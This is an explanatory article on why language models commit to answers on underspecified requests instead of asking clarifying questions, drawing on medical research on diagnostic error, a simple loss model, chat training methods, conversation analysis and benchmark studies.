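# Conversational turn-taking pressure and premature closure in language models

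## What it means for a model to answer too early

Premature closure, in a language model, means committing to an answer before there is enough information to justify it. It usually happens when a request is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out information the right answer depends on. For example, someone might ask an assistant to book a flight to London without mentioning a budget, a departure time or how they feel about layovers. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that no amount of model capability can supply these missing details. The assistant has to ask for them, but it often picks one reading of the request and answers that instead.

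Models do answer too early, but the reason is less clear. One explanation is conversational pressure. Every message in a chat calls for a reply, and the people and models that grade replies during training may rate a finished answer higher than a question. Other explanations attribute the problem to something other than the conversation, and according to one of them, answering first is often the right choice.

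### One question, three kinds of reply

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) shows how three assistants replied on 21 May 2024 to the question "Who is the highest paid football player?" None asked which sport the user meant. GPT-4 named Cristiano Ronaldo and Karim Benzema, both in the Saudi league on around €200 million a year. Gemini named Joe Burrow, a quarterback in the American NFL, on $55 million. Claude 3 Sonnet named Kylian Mbappé of Paris Saint-Germain, on about €72 million.

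The question is an ambiguous request, meaning an underspecified one with several distinct readings, each with its own answer. An assistant can handle it in three ways. The table compares them, using made-up wording and the 2024 salaries from those replies.

| Kind of reply | Example | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer: settles on one reading and answers it | "Joe Burrow, on $55 million a year." | Nothing if the user meant American football, a second attempt if not |
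| Covering answer: answers several readings at once | "In American football, Joe Burrow, on $55 million a year. In soccer, Cristiano Ronaldo and Karim Benzema, on around €200 million each." | Some extra reading |
| Clarifying question: finds out what the user meant before answering | "Do you mean American football or soccer?" | One more message before any answer arrives |

Users can spot a wrong guess more easily in some direct answers than in others. Claude's reply included "football (soccer)" in its first sentence, so an NFL fan could see the mismatch at once, while GPT-4's reply never named the sport. The replies also show an error unrelated to the ambiguity. Both models answered about soccer but named different players, and asking which sport the user meant would not have helped with that.

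### The medical origin of the term

The term "premature closure" comes from research on how doctors get diagnoses wrong. In *Premature conclusions in diagnostic reasoning*, Voytovich, Rippey and Suffredini (1985) gave physicians, residents and medical students three case abstracts and asked for complete and precise lists of each patient's problems. They reported premature closure in the results.

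The finding that later authors keep citing is from Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005), in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*. They took 100 cases in which internists had made a diagnostic error, 33 of which involved a death, and worked back to the causes through records and, where possible, interviews. Cognitive factors contributed to 74% of the cases. The most common single cause was premature closure, by which they meant failing to go on considering reasonable alternatives once a first diagnosis was in place. Faulty knowledge was uncommon. (The reviewers knew in every case that something had gone wrong, which makes it easier to see a point where the doctor should have kept thinking.)

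Medical writers also use the term in a second sense. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care; a scoping review* describes it as a tendency to accept a diagnosis without sufficient information. A doctor can stop thinking too soon despite having every test result, or treat a patient on too little information while still open to other diagnoses. The second sense suits language models better because the information missing from an underspecified request is usually something only the user knows, so the model can't supply it by thinking longer.

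For most of the term's history, researchers inferred premature closure from its supposed results. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, tried to observe it directly. They had 58 medical students diagnose twelve written cases, shown screen by screen, and timed their reading. Some cases opened with a striking but misleading detail, some closed with one, and some had none. Diagnostic accuracy was 27% without the misleading detail, 17% when it came at the end, and 11% when it came at the start. A misleading detail at the end made no significant difference to reading time, but students who met one at the start read faster, at 0.44 seconds a word against 0.49, as one would expect if they had made up their minds and were skimming the rest. Al Essa and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions, which told students to work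 fast and that first impressions are often correct, could have amplified the effect.

Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, admires the experiment but doubts that it found a cause. Norman treats premature closure as a convenient label for how somebody reaches a wrong diagnosis. The decoy is just one more finding to the student, and a program doing plain Bayesian arithmetic on the same case would also shift towards the wrong disease, though by the same amount whether the decoy came early or late.

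The term "premature closure" came to language models from medicine, and Norman's caution applies there too. Researchers who tested models on clinical questions began to sort wrong answers into categories first meant for doctors' errors. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* (2026), for example, uses anchoring, availability and confirmation bias. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) defined premature closure in models as "inappropriate commitment under uncertainty" and found it in all five models they tested on medical tasks. This broad definition covers cases where the model should have asked a question, refused to answer, or sent the patient to hospital. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) uses "premature answering" for much the same thing.

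The behaviour also occurs outside medicine. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) examined 72 model replies to people unsure about ambiguous social situations, and 63 of them resolved the ambiguity into a more definite interpretation or recommendation. None of this work explains why models do this. *CLIMB* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosis through conversation, borrows the term from Graber and colleagues but explicitly warns that research on doctors does not identify the mechanism behind a model's failure.

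### How much information is enough

The definition turns on the word "enough", and a little arithmetic pins it down. Let p be the probability that the likeliest reading is the one the user meant. Let r be the cost to the user of correcting a wrong answer, c the cost of being asked, and h the cost of reading a covering answer, all on one scale. The expected losses are then:

- direct answer: (1 − p)r
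- clarifying question: c
- covering answer: h

The best reply is the one with the smallest loss for the user, so a direct answer is premature when either of the other two would have led to a smaller loss.

Suppose p = 0.6, r = 0.5, c = 0.1 and h = 0.15. Answering directly has an expected loss of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, compared with 0.15 for covering both readings and 0.1 for asking, so the assistant should ask. If the user has been talking about the NFL for ten minutes and p is 0.9, the expected loss from answering directly drops to 0.05, so the assistant should answer. In general, answering directly has a lower expected loss than asking when p is above 1 − c/r, which is 0.8 in this example.

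The choice between asking and covering depends only on whether c or h is smaller, not on p. An answer can cover two kinds of football in two sentences, but covering a request with nine readings would take a page, so h would be larger.

Medicine has had a similar rule for decades. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two cut-offs for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower cut-off, treats without further tests above the upper one, and tests only in between, where a test is worth its risks. The cut-offs depend on the reliability and danger of the test and on the benefits and risks of the treatment. In computing, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) addressed the related problem of combining automated services with a user's direct control, using a scheduling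 assistant as the example.

People seem to follow something like the rule without calculating. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked 125 people to play roles such as a bartender whose customer says "What drinks do you have?" They could list the soft drinks, list the cocktails, list everything or ask what the customer wanted. With a long menu, people asked more often when they had no idea of the customer's taste than when they had a good idea. With a short menu, uncertainty made no clear difference to asking, and people listed everything more often. The rule favors this covering answer when the menu is short because h is small.

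The model that Tsvilodub and colleagues fitted to these choices is close to the loss rule. A short answer is worth 1 if it matches the customer's goal and 0 if it doesn't, so r is 1. The full list is worth 1 minus a penalty, which corresponds to h. The model calculates the expected regret of the best available answer, which is how much the speaker expects to lose by answering now instead of with full information. For these payoffs, the regret is the smaller of 1 − p and h. The probability of asking increases smoothly as this regret rises past a set level, whereas the loss rule would switch from answering to asking all at once.

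Their second experiment varied how serious a mistake would be. About 120 people rated how likely they were to ask or act in imagined scenes, such as a friend in a kitchen telling them to get a pot from "the cabinet". Going from one closed cabinet to two raised the rating for asking by an estimated 20 points on a 100-point scale, and a third cabinet added nothing. Higher stakes (breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer rather than opening the wrong cabinet) also raised it, but only by an estimated 4.5 points or so. So people consider the seriousness of a mistake, at least in imagined scenes, but give it less weight than their uncertainty about what the speaker means.

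The loss rule is simple because it assumes that the question is good, that the user can answer it, and that the user notices when an answer is wrong.

Without the first assumption, asking leads to a greater loss. Suppose the assistant responds to the football question by asking whether the user means salary or total earnings. The user's reply leaves the sport unknown, so the loss is 0.1 for the question plus 0.2 for the guess that follows, which is worse than guessing immediately. The loss is the same if the question is a good one but the user doesn't know the answer. Dong and colleagues handle this by valuing each question separately. The value of a question is the expected value of the best action after hearing the reply, minus the value of the best action now, and the assistant should ask only if that difference exceeds c. If the question settles everything, the difference is (1 − p)r,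 which gives the simple rule again. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states in general form that a question cannot have positive value if its answer would change nothing. Asking such a question is over-asking, and so is asking one that burdens the user more than it helps.

The third assumption matters most, because without it r can become very large. Suppose a wrong answer causes a loss of 0.5 if the user spots and corrects it and 5 if the user acts on it without noticing the error, and that users spot four in five wrong answers. Then r is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.4. Answering was clearly right at p = 0.9 before, but its expected loss is now 0.14, compared with 0.1 for asking a question, so the assistant should ask. Errors that can't be undone also increase r, even if users notice them. If r is 10 and the loss from asking is still 0.1, the assistant should answer directly only when p is above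 0.99.

This is also why a fixed cut-off such as "ask when less than 80% sure" works badly across tasks. The right cut-off depends on r and c, which differ between a trivia question and an agent about to spend the user's money.

### How developers make a chat assistant

If models answer when asking would lead to smaller losses, training is the obvious place to look for the cause. Training varies between developers, but it generally has four parts.

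The first is pretraining, in which the developer trains a network on an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it is not yet an assistant. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, depending on what kind of document the text resembles.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The developer collects example conversations with the kind of assistant messages it wants, and trains the model to produce those messages. From these examples the model learns the form of a chat, including what an assistant's message usually contains. If nearly all the examples consist of a request and then an answer, the model learns to respond to requests with answers.

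Then comes preference optimisation. A rater, who may be a person or another model, looks at two or more replies to the same conversation and judges which is better. The resulting pairs of preferred and rejected replies are the preference data. One way to use them is to train a reward model, which learns to give any reply a score, and then to adjust the assistant by reinforcement learning so that it produces replies with higher scores. Another is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the assistant on the pairs themselves. For a preferred reply A and a rejected reply B, DPO pushes up the quantity

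log σ( β log [π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log [π(B)/π₀(B)] )

where π is the probability that the model now gives to a reply in that conversation, π₀ the probability it gave before this stage, β a constant that the developer sets, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In plain words, A gains probability relative to B, measured from where the model started. If A is a complete answer and B a clarifying question, each such pair makes asking a little less likely compared with answering.

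The fourth part is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with a known solution or code that must pass a set of tests. A program checks the result instead of a rater, and the model gets a reward if the result is right. In the simplest form of this training, nobody replies to the model, so it gets no reward if it ends with a question, even a sensible one.

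### The hypothesis and its rivals

A turn is one party's uninterrupted contribution to a conversation, which in a chat system is one message. The explanation examined here for why models answer too early has three steps. First, the user's turn calls for a reply from the assistant. Second, in the training examples, that reply is an answer. Third, raters prefer replies that look complete, and preference optimisation strengthens the habit of answering.

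Zhang and colleagues speculate that the standard way of rating responses encourages models to answer too early. Raters see the conversation so far and rank candidates for the next message only. A clarifying question becomes useful only after the user has replied and the assistant has used the reply, which the rater never sees. So the rater may well favour an answer that presumes too much over a question that, taken alone, delivers nothing. As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues tested training small models on preferences that take the later exchange into account. *Overcoming RLHF* (2024) reports that leading models tended to answer underspecified queries directly or hedge when a few questions would have served better, but this finding is not evidence of what causes the behaviour.

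The links could also fail separately. If fine-tuning leaves a model that rarely asks questions, few of the replies that raters compare will be questions, so the raters' preferences, whatever they are, will have little effect. The fine-tuning examples would then be the cause, and changing the raters' instructions would do little.

A closely related competing explanation also holds that models learn what gets rewarded, but it doesn't depend on conversation or raters. Handler and colleagues note that multiple-choice tests in medicine generally assume that one option is correct and reward selecting it. Dong and colleagues similarly criticize agent benchmarks for often assuming that the user's first instruction is complete. A developer who trains and selects models on tasks like these would get a model that always commits to an answer, even if every human rater liked clarifying questions.

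Another possibility is that answering first is often correct. The loss rule favors it whenever p is high or mistakes cause little loss, and people act accordingly. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) looked at dialogues in which one person gives another building instructions, and found that speakers often seemed to leave references vague on purpose, for brevity, where spelling them out would not have helped the task. An ambiguity of the kind under study appeared near the subject of a later clarification question only once. If most underspecified requests to chat assistants are like that, a low rate of asking does not indicate a fault, and the cases that need explaining are those where r is high and the model still answers.

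The last rival explanation is that the model fails to detect that anything is missing. Handler and colleagues lean toward this view. They suggest that models react more readily to explicit signs of danger than to missing information, and that detecting missing information takes a separate ability to reason about whether the question can be answered at all. On this account, pressure to reply doesn't explain the early answer, since a model that detects no gap has nothing to ask about. The two accounts predict different things about a model that answers an ambiguous request directly. If the model fails to detect the ambiguity, it should also do badly when asked outright whether the request is ambiguous. If it can list the possible readings when asked but still answers only one of them unprompted, something other than a failure to detect the ambiguity is keeping it from asking for clarification.

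## The obligation to reply, in human conversation and in the chat format

The conversational explanation starts from the claim that a user's message calls for a reply. In human conversation, a person who is asked a question also has to respond, and usually does so within a fraction of a second. But the research that found this also shows that people often respond with a question of their own, and that nobody treats this as a failure to reply. A model that had simply absorbed the norms of human conversation would have no reason to avoid clarifying questions.

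### Who speaks next

Conversation analysts study recordings of everyday talk in fine detail. Their best-known account of turn-taking comes from Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson (1974), in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*. On this account, speakers build their turns from units such as a sentence, a clause or a single word. Listeners can usually tell in advance where a unit will end, and the speaker may change at each of those points. Three rules apply there, in this order:

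1. If the current speaker has selected someone, for instance by asking them a question, that person must speak next and nobody else may.
2. If the current speaker has selected nobody, whoever starts first gets the turn.
3. If nobody starts, the current speaker may go on, and the rules apply again at the end of the next unit.

Rule 1 is the nearest thing in human conversation to a pressure to reply. It also affects how people interpret silence. After a general remark, silence may just mean that the talk has lapsed. After a question to a particular person, people attribute the silence to that person, and the longer it lasts, the more it suggests a problem. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) describes a telephone caller who asked whether the other person would be in the office on Monday, heard nothing for two seconds and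 supplied the answer, "Probably not."

Most replies come much sooner than that. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers et al., 2009) compared ten languages and found that speakers of all of them avoid talking over each other and keep the silence between turns short. The average gap after a yes/no question was 208 milliseconds, according to the summary in *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, and ranged from 7 milliseconds for Japanese speakers to 469 for Danish speakers. A later analysis of 24 languages, cited in *Human turn-taking development*, put the average gap between turns at 59 milliseconds.

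These gaps are too short for anyone to wait for the end of a question before starting to think about a reply. Levinson and Torreira point out that people need at least 600 milliseconds to prepare even one word, so they must begin planning a reply while the other person is still talking. This could well lead people to settle on an interpretation too soon. It can't explain why a chat model does so, because the model receives the whole message before it produces anything, and nobody else will take the turn if it is slow.

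### Why a question calls for an answer

The turn-taking rules determine who speaks, but not what they say. The obligation to answer comes from a separate structure, the adjacency pair, which is a sequence of two turns by different speakers in which the first makes a particular kind of second turn relevant. A greeting calls for a greeting, an invitation for an acceptance or a refusal, and a question for an answer. Someone who is asked a question is therefore obliged both to speak next and to answer.

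A speaker can meet the first obligation while postponing the second. In a recording that Sacks and colleagues quote to show how short a turn can be, Anna asks Bea, "Was last night the first time you met Missiz Kelly?" After a one-second pause, Bea says, "Met whom?" Anna repeats the name, and Bea says, "Yes."

Bea speaks when it is her turn, but her "Met whom?" leaves Anna's question open and starts a new adjacency pair, which Anna has to complete by responding. The turn then returns to Bea, who still has to answer the original question and does so. Conversation analysts call this inner pair an insertion sequence.

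Bea's difficulty was that she had missed or not recognised a name. People use the same structure when they have understood every word but lack a detail they need to answer. If a customer asks a travel agent what a flight to London costs, the agent may ask when they want to go, hear "in March" and then give the price. The customer won't feel that the agent has dodged the question. The agent could even ask a second question before answering, such as whether the customer wants a return ticket.

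The obligation to reply, the first step of the conversational explanation, doesn't by itself lead to early answers. A user's turn may call for a reply, but a clarifying question such as "When do you want to go?" is also a reply. The explanation needs its other steps, in which training examples and raters' preferences teach the model to reply with an answer.

### How often people stop to sort out a misunderstanding

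In conversation analysis, "repair" means the ways people deal with problems of speaking, hearing and understanding. In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) counted how often listeners started a repair in 48.5 hours of informal conversation between friends and relatives, in 12 languages from eight language families. They found 2,053 cases, or about one every 1.4 minutes.

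Almost all of these took one of three forms. The listener can signal a problem without locating it ("Huh?"), ask about one part of what the speaker said ("Who?"), or offer a possible reading for the speaker to confirm ("She had a boy?"). In every language, people tended to choose the most specific form they could manage. This takes the listener slightly more effort but saves the speaker some, because the speaker usually has to repeat everything after "Huh?" but only has to say yes to a correct guess. On average, the question and the fix together took no longer than the turn that caused the trouble.

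These figures show that people readily interrupt the progress of a conversation and have easy ways of doing it, but we can't infer from them how often an assistant should ask. Much human repair deals with mishearing, which doesn't happen in typed text. Noise, for example, raised the estimated chance that a listener would choose a "Huh?" over something more specific from 39% to 78%. Dingemanse and colleagues also counted repairs, not underspecified requests, so we can't tell from their data what share of such requests people question.

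People are also less hurried when they ask repair questions. Kendrick (2015), in *The intersection of turn-taking and repair*, timed 169 of these questions in English conversation and found that they came most often after about 700 milliseconds, compared with 100 to 300 for turns in general. In the extra time, listeners sometimes worked out what the speaker had meant, looked puzzled, or gave the speaker a chance to fix the problem unasked.

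That last habit fits a pattern that Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977) called the preference for self-correction. They used "preference" as a technical term for the way conversation is organised, which favours speakers correcting themselves, and not for what the participants want. (It has no connection with the preference data used in training.)

Kendrick argues that repair takes priority over other turns, and Sacks and colleagues had earlier observed a similar priority in who gets to speak. In one of their recordings, a visitor remarks that the place looks different, and someone begins telling the visitor about all the new things to see. Another person then asks, "It does?" and the person describing the new things gives way. If models had picked up this norm, they would tend to ask when they had trouble understanding something.

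### When people let a misunderstanding wait

People don't check everything. They aim to understand each other well enough for the purpose at hand, and psychologists call the process of establishing that understanding "grounding". A clarifying question is one way to do it, but a nod or an answer is often enough. Sacks and colleagues observe that each turn shows how its speaker understood the previous one, which gives the previous speaker a chance to object. If Bea had answered Anna's question with a story about somebody else, Anna would have noticed and said so.

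Clark and Brennan (1991) explain in *Grounding in communication* that how people ground a conversation depends on their purpose and the medium. Each medium allows some techniques and rules out others, and each technique takes effort. Handing over the turn takes very little effort face to face but much more in a letter. Brennan notes in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* that people using email, fax or post therefore tend to produce larger instalments before checking that the other person has understood.

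The medium therefore shifts the cut-off in the loss rule, 1 − c/r. Suppose the loss from correcting a wrong answer (r) is 0.5 in both media, while the loss from asking (c) is 0.02 for a quick "Who?" across a table and 0.1 for a typed question. The cut-off is then 0.96 at the table and 0.8 in the chat, so someone who is 90% sure what the other person means should ask at the table and answer in the chat. Some of the difference between people talking and models typing would be sensible even if nothing in training discouraged questions.

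### Builders who act first and check afterwards

Comparing people and models on the same unclear requests gives a more direct test. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* used 100 dialogues from a building game set in Minecraft. One player, the architect, can see the structure the pair must build but can't touch any blocks. The other, the builder, places blocks according to the architect's instructions. The researchers gave language models the same dialogues up to chosen points and compared what the models did next with what the human builder had done.

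Human builders asked at least one clarifying question in 77% of the dialogues, usually about a detail the architect had left out ("what color blocks?"). But they asked no questions in the 16 places where a phrase could have referred to more than one thing in the world. Among the models, the older Llama 2 asked no relevant questions, and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters asked the most, with five.

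People instead acted and then checked. In one dialogue the architect referred to "the previous one", which had two possible meanings. The builder guessed wrong, corrected the mistake when the architect objected, and asked, "like that?" At the same point a model asked which of the two the architect meant. The model's question would have saved some work here, but the builder's guess was reasonable too, because a misplaced block is easy to move and so r in the loss rule was small.

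None of the models asked "like that?" as the builders did, and that check is what makes an early guess safe. A builder who places four blocks and looks up for approval has committed to very little compared with a chat assistant that guesses and then writes a page. If the assistant doesn't state its guess, the user has to discover any misreading themselves.

This study shows that models can produce a relevant question when the set-up invites one, but not that they do so by default or that they ask more than people do. The instructions required the model builders to include a question if anything was potentially unclear, while the human builders had no such instruction. The required reply format also had separate fields for blocks to add, blocks to remove and a question, so a model could act and ask in the same message. An ordinary chat model is given neither this instruction nor this format.

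### One reading at a time, or all of them at once

People on internet forums answer strangers in writing, which is closer to what a chat assistant does. *No Questions are Stupid, but some are Poorly Posed* (Srikanth, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) uses 500 questions from a Reddit forum for questions on any topic. One asked why the TI-84 calculator is still "so huge" after 20 years. Someone explained why it is so popular in schools, and the asker replied that they had meant its physical size.

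For each question, the researchers had two models generate a list of possible readings, about nine on average after removing duplicates. They then used another model to check which readings each forum comment addressed, and did the same for answers from 12 chat models. On average, a single forum comment addressed 44% of the readings, and a single model answer addressed 77%. For 84% of the questions, the chat models together addressed every reading that the commenters had addressed, and sometimes more.

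These models usually covered several readings of a question instead of settling on one, even though the prompt limited them to five sentences. This complicates the picture of premature closure, although the models still answered without asking which reading was meant. An answer that covers many readings may also still give too little attention to the right one. For the question "Why can't I get drunk?", most people took the asker to be wondering whether something about how they drank was to blame, while the models brought up the legal drinking age and medicines that interact with alcohol.

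The gap between 44% and 77% probably overstates the difference in strategy. An answer counted as addressing a reading if it contained information that would answer it, even if the writer didn't have that reading in mind, so longer answers would tend to score higher. Human commenters also had no length to fill and could leave other readings to other commenters, which an assistant can't do. Two of the models tested, or close relatives of them, had helped write the list of readings, but this seems to have made little difference, since all 12 models scored between 75% and 80%.

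Srikanth and colleagues describe the human approach as negotiation, in which people pick a reading and the asker's response shows whether it was the right one. A commenter can also make the guess explicit. When someone asked whether the tone of a siren depends on the speed of the vehicle, a commenter asked if they meant the way the pitch rises as an ambulance approaches, then explained the Doppler effect in case they did. The asker replied that they hadn't meant that. Because the commenter had combined a clarifying question with a direct answer, a correct guess would have given the asker the answer without another exchange.

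Askers responded to a larger share of comments when commenters disagreed more about what the question meant (a correlation of 0.44). Even so, in the larger pool of posts from which the researchers drew their sample, askers responded to only about 7% of comments. Srikanth and colleagues didn't count how often people or models asked a question back, and a request to answer in five sentences or fewer gives a model little encouragement to ask one. Their results support a difference in how much people and models cover, but provide little evidence about which ask more questions.

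### How the chat format works

A chat looks like an exchange of separate messages, but the model works on one long string of tokens. Before each reply, the software assembles that string according to a fixed pattern, the chat template:

1. It starts with the developer's instructions, if there are any, between markers that identify them as instructions.
2. It adds every message so far, in order. A marker before each message gives the role of the sender, user or assistant, and another marker shows where the message ends.
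3. After the latest user message, it adds the marker that opens an assistant message and leaves the rest blank.

The model then continues the string one token at a time. When it produces the end-of-turn marker, the software stops the model, displays the message and waits for the user.

The chat template applies turn-taking rule 1 after every user message. The software always selects the assistant to speak next, whether the user has asked a question, said thanks or accidentally sent an unfinished message. The model can't leave the turn to someone else. It could in principle send an empty message by producing the end-of-turn marker immediately, but its training examples make this unlikely.

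The fixed order of turns also makes a chat more like an interview than a conversation. Sacks and colleagues noted that turns get longer as a system of talk assigns more of them in advance, with casual conversation at one extreme and debates near the other. A chat assigns every turn in advance, but their observation was about people, and the length of a model's messages depends on its training.

In supervised fine-tuning, the example conversations follow the same template. The quantity that training reduces, the loss, usually counts only the assistant's tokens:

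L = − Σ mₜ log π(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t, π is the probability that the model gives it after everything earlier in the conversation, and mₜ is 1 inside assistant messages (including their end-of-turn markers) and 0 everywhere else.

This formula doesn't favour answers over questions. If an example contains a clarifying question, training makes the model more likely to ask that question and then stop and wait for a reply. But the formula doesn't give the question any credit for what follows. Suppose an example assistant asks about dates, the user replies "in March", and the assistant then finds the right flight. The model learns to imitate both assistant messages, each in its own context, but the success of the second doesn't make the first more probable.

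How often a model asks clarifying questions depends heavily on how often its training examples contain them. For example, 95 of 100 similar ambiguous requests in the training data might get an answer and five a clarifying question. If the reply is treated as a single choice between the two, the loss is lowest when the model gives asking a probability of 5%. Developers often lower a setting called temperature when they run a model, which makes its more probable options even more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, the 5% shrinks to 0.05² / (0.05² + 0.95²), or about 0.3%, and a model that always takes the most probable option never asks a question in response to these requests.

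Conversely, if 60 of the 100 examples contained a question, a model that always took the most probable option would ask every time. Training with the template and the loss passes on whichever behavior is more common in the examples, and sampling at a low temperature makes that behavior even more frequent.

### What typed chat takes away

The template still allows the clarifying question, people's most explicit tool, but it removes several tools that take less effort, as the table shows for ordinary typed chat.

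| What people do in conversation | What it achieves | In typed chat |
|---|---|---|
| Wait a moment before replying | The speaker may add the missing detail unasked | The assistant's turn opens as soon as the user presses send |
| Look puzzled, or say "hm?" | Signals a problem at almost no cost | The user can't see a face, and "Hm?" would take up a whole message |
| Interrupt | Catches a misunderstanding before it grows | The assistant sees a message only once it is complete; the user can usually stop a reply, but not redirect it in mid-sentence |
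| Ask a question before answering | Obtains the missing information | Still possible, at the cost of a full exchange of messages |
| Correct a misreading after hearing the answer | Puts the conversation back on course | Still possible, once the user has read enough of the answer to notice |

Losing the pause may matter more than it seems to. In Kendrick's recordings, silence worked partly as an invitation, because the speaker could hear that something was wrong and fix it. A chat user who waits 20 seconds for a reply learns only that the model is slow. Human builders in the Minecraft game also interrupted a series of instructions to ask questions like "are we repeating the pattern?", which an assistant can't do while the user is still typing.

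Typed chat has advantages too. Both sides can reread everything, and a user who spots a gap in their request can often edit and resend it. Voice assistants that listen while they talk can restore some of what typing removes. In typed chat, though, an assistant that is slightly unsure has fewer options than a person would. It can send a full clarifying question or an answer, perhaps with its guess stated at the top. This could make the model more likely to answer in borderline cases, even if no one trained it to prefer answering.

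### Separating the format from the training

It is hard to measure how much the format contributes, because researchers would have to change it while keeping everything else the same. They could compare a base model, fresh from pretraining, with its chat-tuned version. If the chat-tuned version asked fewer questions, the template might be responsible, but so might the example conversations, the raters or the later training on checkable tasks. A base model might also produce a question only because it was continuing a page of exam questions.

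Another option is to run one chat-tuned model both with the chat template and with the conversation written as a plain transcript. This keeps the model's parameters the same, but its chat tuning didn't cover plain transcripts, so a change in how often it asked clarifying questions could reflect general confusion. Researchers would at least need to check that it didn't also start asking them about requests that already included all the necessary information.

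A cleaner experiment would be to fine-tune the same base model twice on the same conversations, once with the ordinary template and once with a template that lets either party wait or send several short messages in a row. If both versions asked about underspecified requests equally often, the restriction to one complete message per turn could hardly be the cause. Training another pair of models with the same template but different shares of examples that contain questions would show how much the examples matter.

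Neither of the comparisons with people isolated the effect of the chat format. Srikanth and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, and the building study gave its models a special reply form and told them to ask questions. Counts of clarifying questions in chat logs can't separate the effect of the format from that of training, and experiments that track grounding acts through fine-tuning and DPO change the training, not the format. How much the format contributes is therefore unsettled. The template can't force a model to answer early, since it allows a question as well as an answer. But it could still contribute by requiring a full exchange of messages for each question, or by giving the model a fixed place to produce whatever kind of message its training favoured.

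## How often models answer when they should ask

Estimates of how often models answer when they should ask a clarifying question range from about a quarter of the time to nearly always. Much of that spread comes from how researchers build the tests. Models usually ask more often when their instructions mention asking, and researchers disagree about which requests call for a question.

### From search engines to ambiguous questions

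Much of the early work on clarifying questions concerned search engines, because people type short queries that could mean several things. Two datasets from this work, Qulac (2019) and ClariQ (2020), let researchers test a system's questions without live users. The system had to write or pick a good clarifying question for an ambiguous query. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, point out that this tests only one step. A system could pick the best question every time and still misjudge when to ask one.

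For AmbigQA (2020), annotators took factual questions that people had typed into Google, wrote out the different readings and answered each one. They marked more than half of the questions as ambiguous. Many of the ambiguities are easy to miss. For example, the date a film "came out" could be the date of its premiere or of its general release. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) count 3,649 readings for 1,142 of the ambiguous questions, or about 3.2 each.

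This doesn't mean an assistant should ask for clarification on about half of all questions. Two release dates fit in one sentence, so an answer that covers both takes the user very little effort to read, and the loss rule favours it. AmbigQA measures how common ambiguity is and whether a system can find the possible readings, but it doesn't test the choice between answering and asking.

### What GPT-4 did by default

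*On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) examines the choice between answering and asking by sorting a chatbot's replies into types. If someone asks whether their outfit is appropriate for tonight's event, the chatbot can refuse, say yes, list everything that might matter (dress code, fabric, colours), ask what the person is wearing and what the dress code is, or ask a long list of questions. Herlihy and colleagues call listing everything that might matter "hedging", which is close to a covering answer, and count more than three questions as "interrogation".

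Researchers gave GPT-4 its default instructions and two sets of requests. One was a sample of 600 queries from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. A language model classified more than 23% of these as critically underspecified, meaning that they would be hard to answer well without the missing facts. One example is "A friend of mine barely talks to me anymore and I don't know why." The other set was made-up requests for films, gifts and plants. In both sets, GPT-4 answered directly far more often than it responded in any other way, even when a request was critically underspecified.

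A second experiment tested whether asking would have helped. A simulated user wanted a film that met up to four requirements but mentioned only some of them. If GPT-4 recommended films straight away, the exercise ended there. If it asked a question, the simulated user answered and GPT-4 then recommended films. The films met more of the requirements when GPT-4 had asked first, especially when the user had initially mentioned one requirement or none.

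The design favoured asking in two ways. The simulated user always answered truthfully and never gave up on the conversation. The score was also an average over all recommended films, so a list with one perfect film and four poor ones scored badly, even though a real user could have picked the perfect one.

### Counting questions in chat logs

Herlihy and colleagues simulated the conversations in their film test, while *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) used logs of real ones. The logs came from WildChat, where people used OpenAI's models for free in exchange for sharing their chats, and from Microsoft's Bing Chat. For comparison, the study used MultiWOZ, in which one person plays the user and another plays the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled each message with the grounding acts it contained, such as clarifications, follow-up questions and acknowledgements.

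Their best-known finding is that models clarify three times less often than people. The table shows the numbers behind it.

| Share of turns labelled as clarification | Users | Assistants |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat and Bing Chat (the assistant is a model) | 6% | 2% |
| MultiWOZ (the assistant is a person) | 3% | 2% |

The "three times" figure comes from the first row, which compares users clarifying what a model wrote with models clarifying what a user wrote, which is a different job. The second column compares models with people doing the same job, and their rates are equal. The definition of clarification also includes clearing up a misunderstanding unprompted, so some of the users' 6% could be explanations rather than questions.

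The MultiWOZ sample had only 490 dialogues, and Shaikh and colleagues warn that differences between the users' tasks make direct comparison hard. A person who has been told exactly what to book may leave out less than a WildChat user. Still, these logs don't show that models ask for clarification less often than human assistants do.

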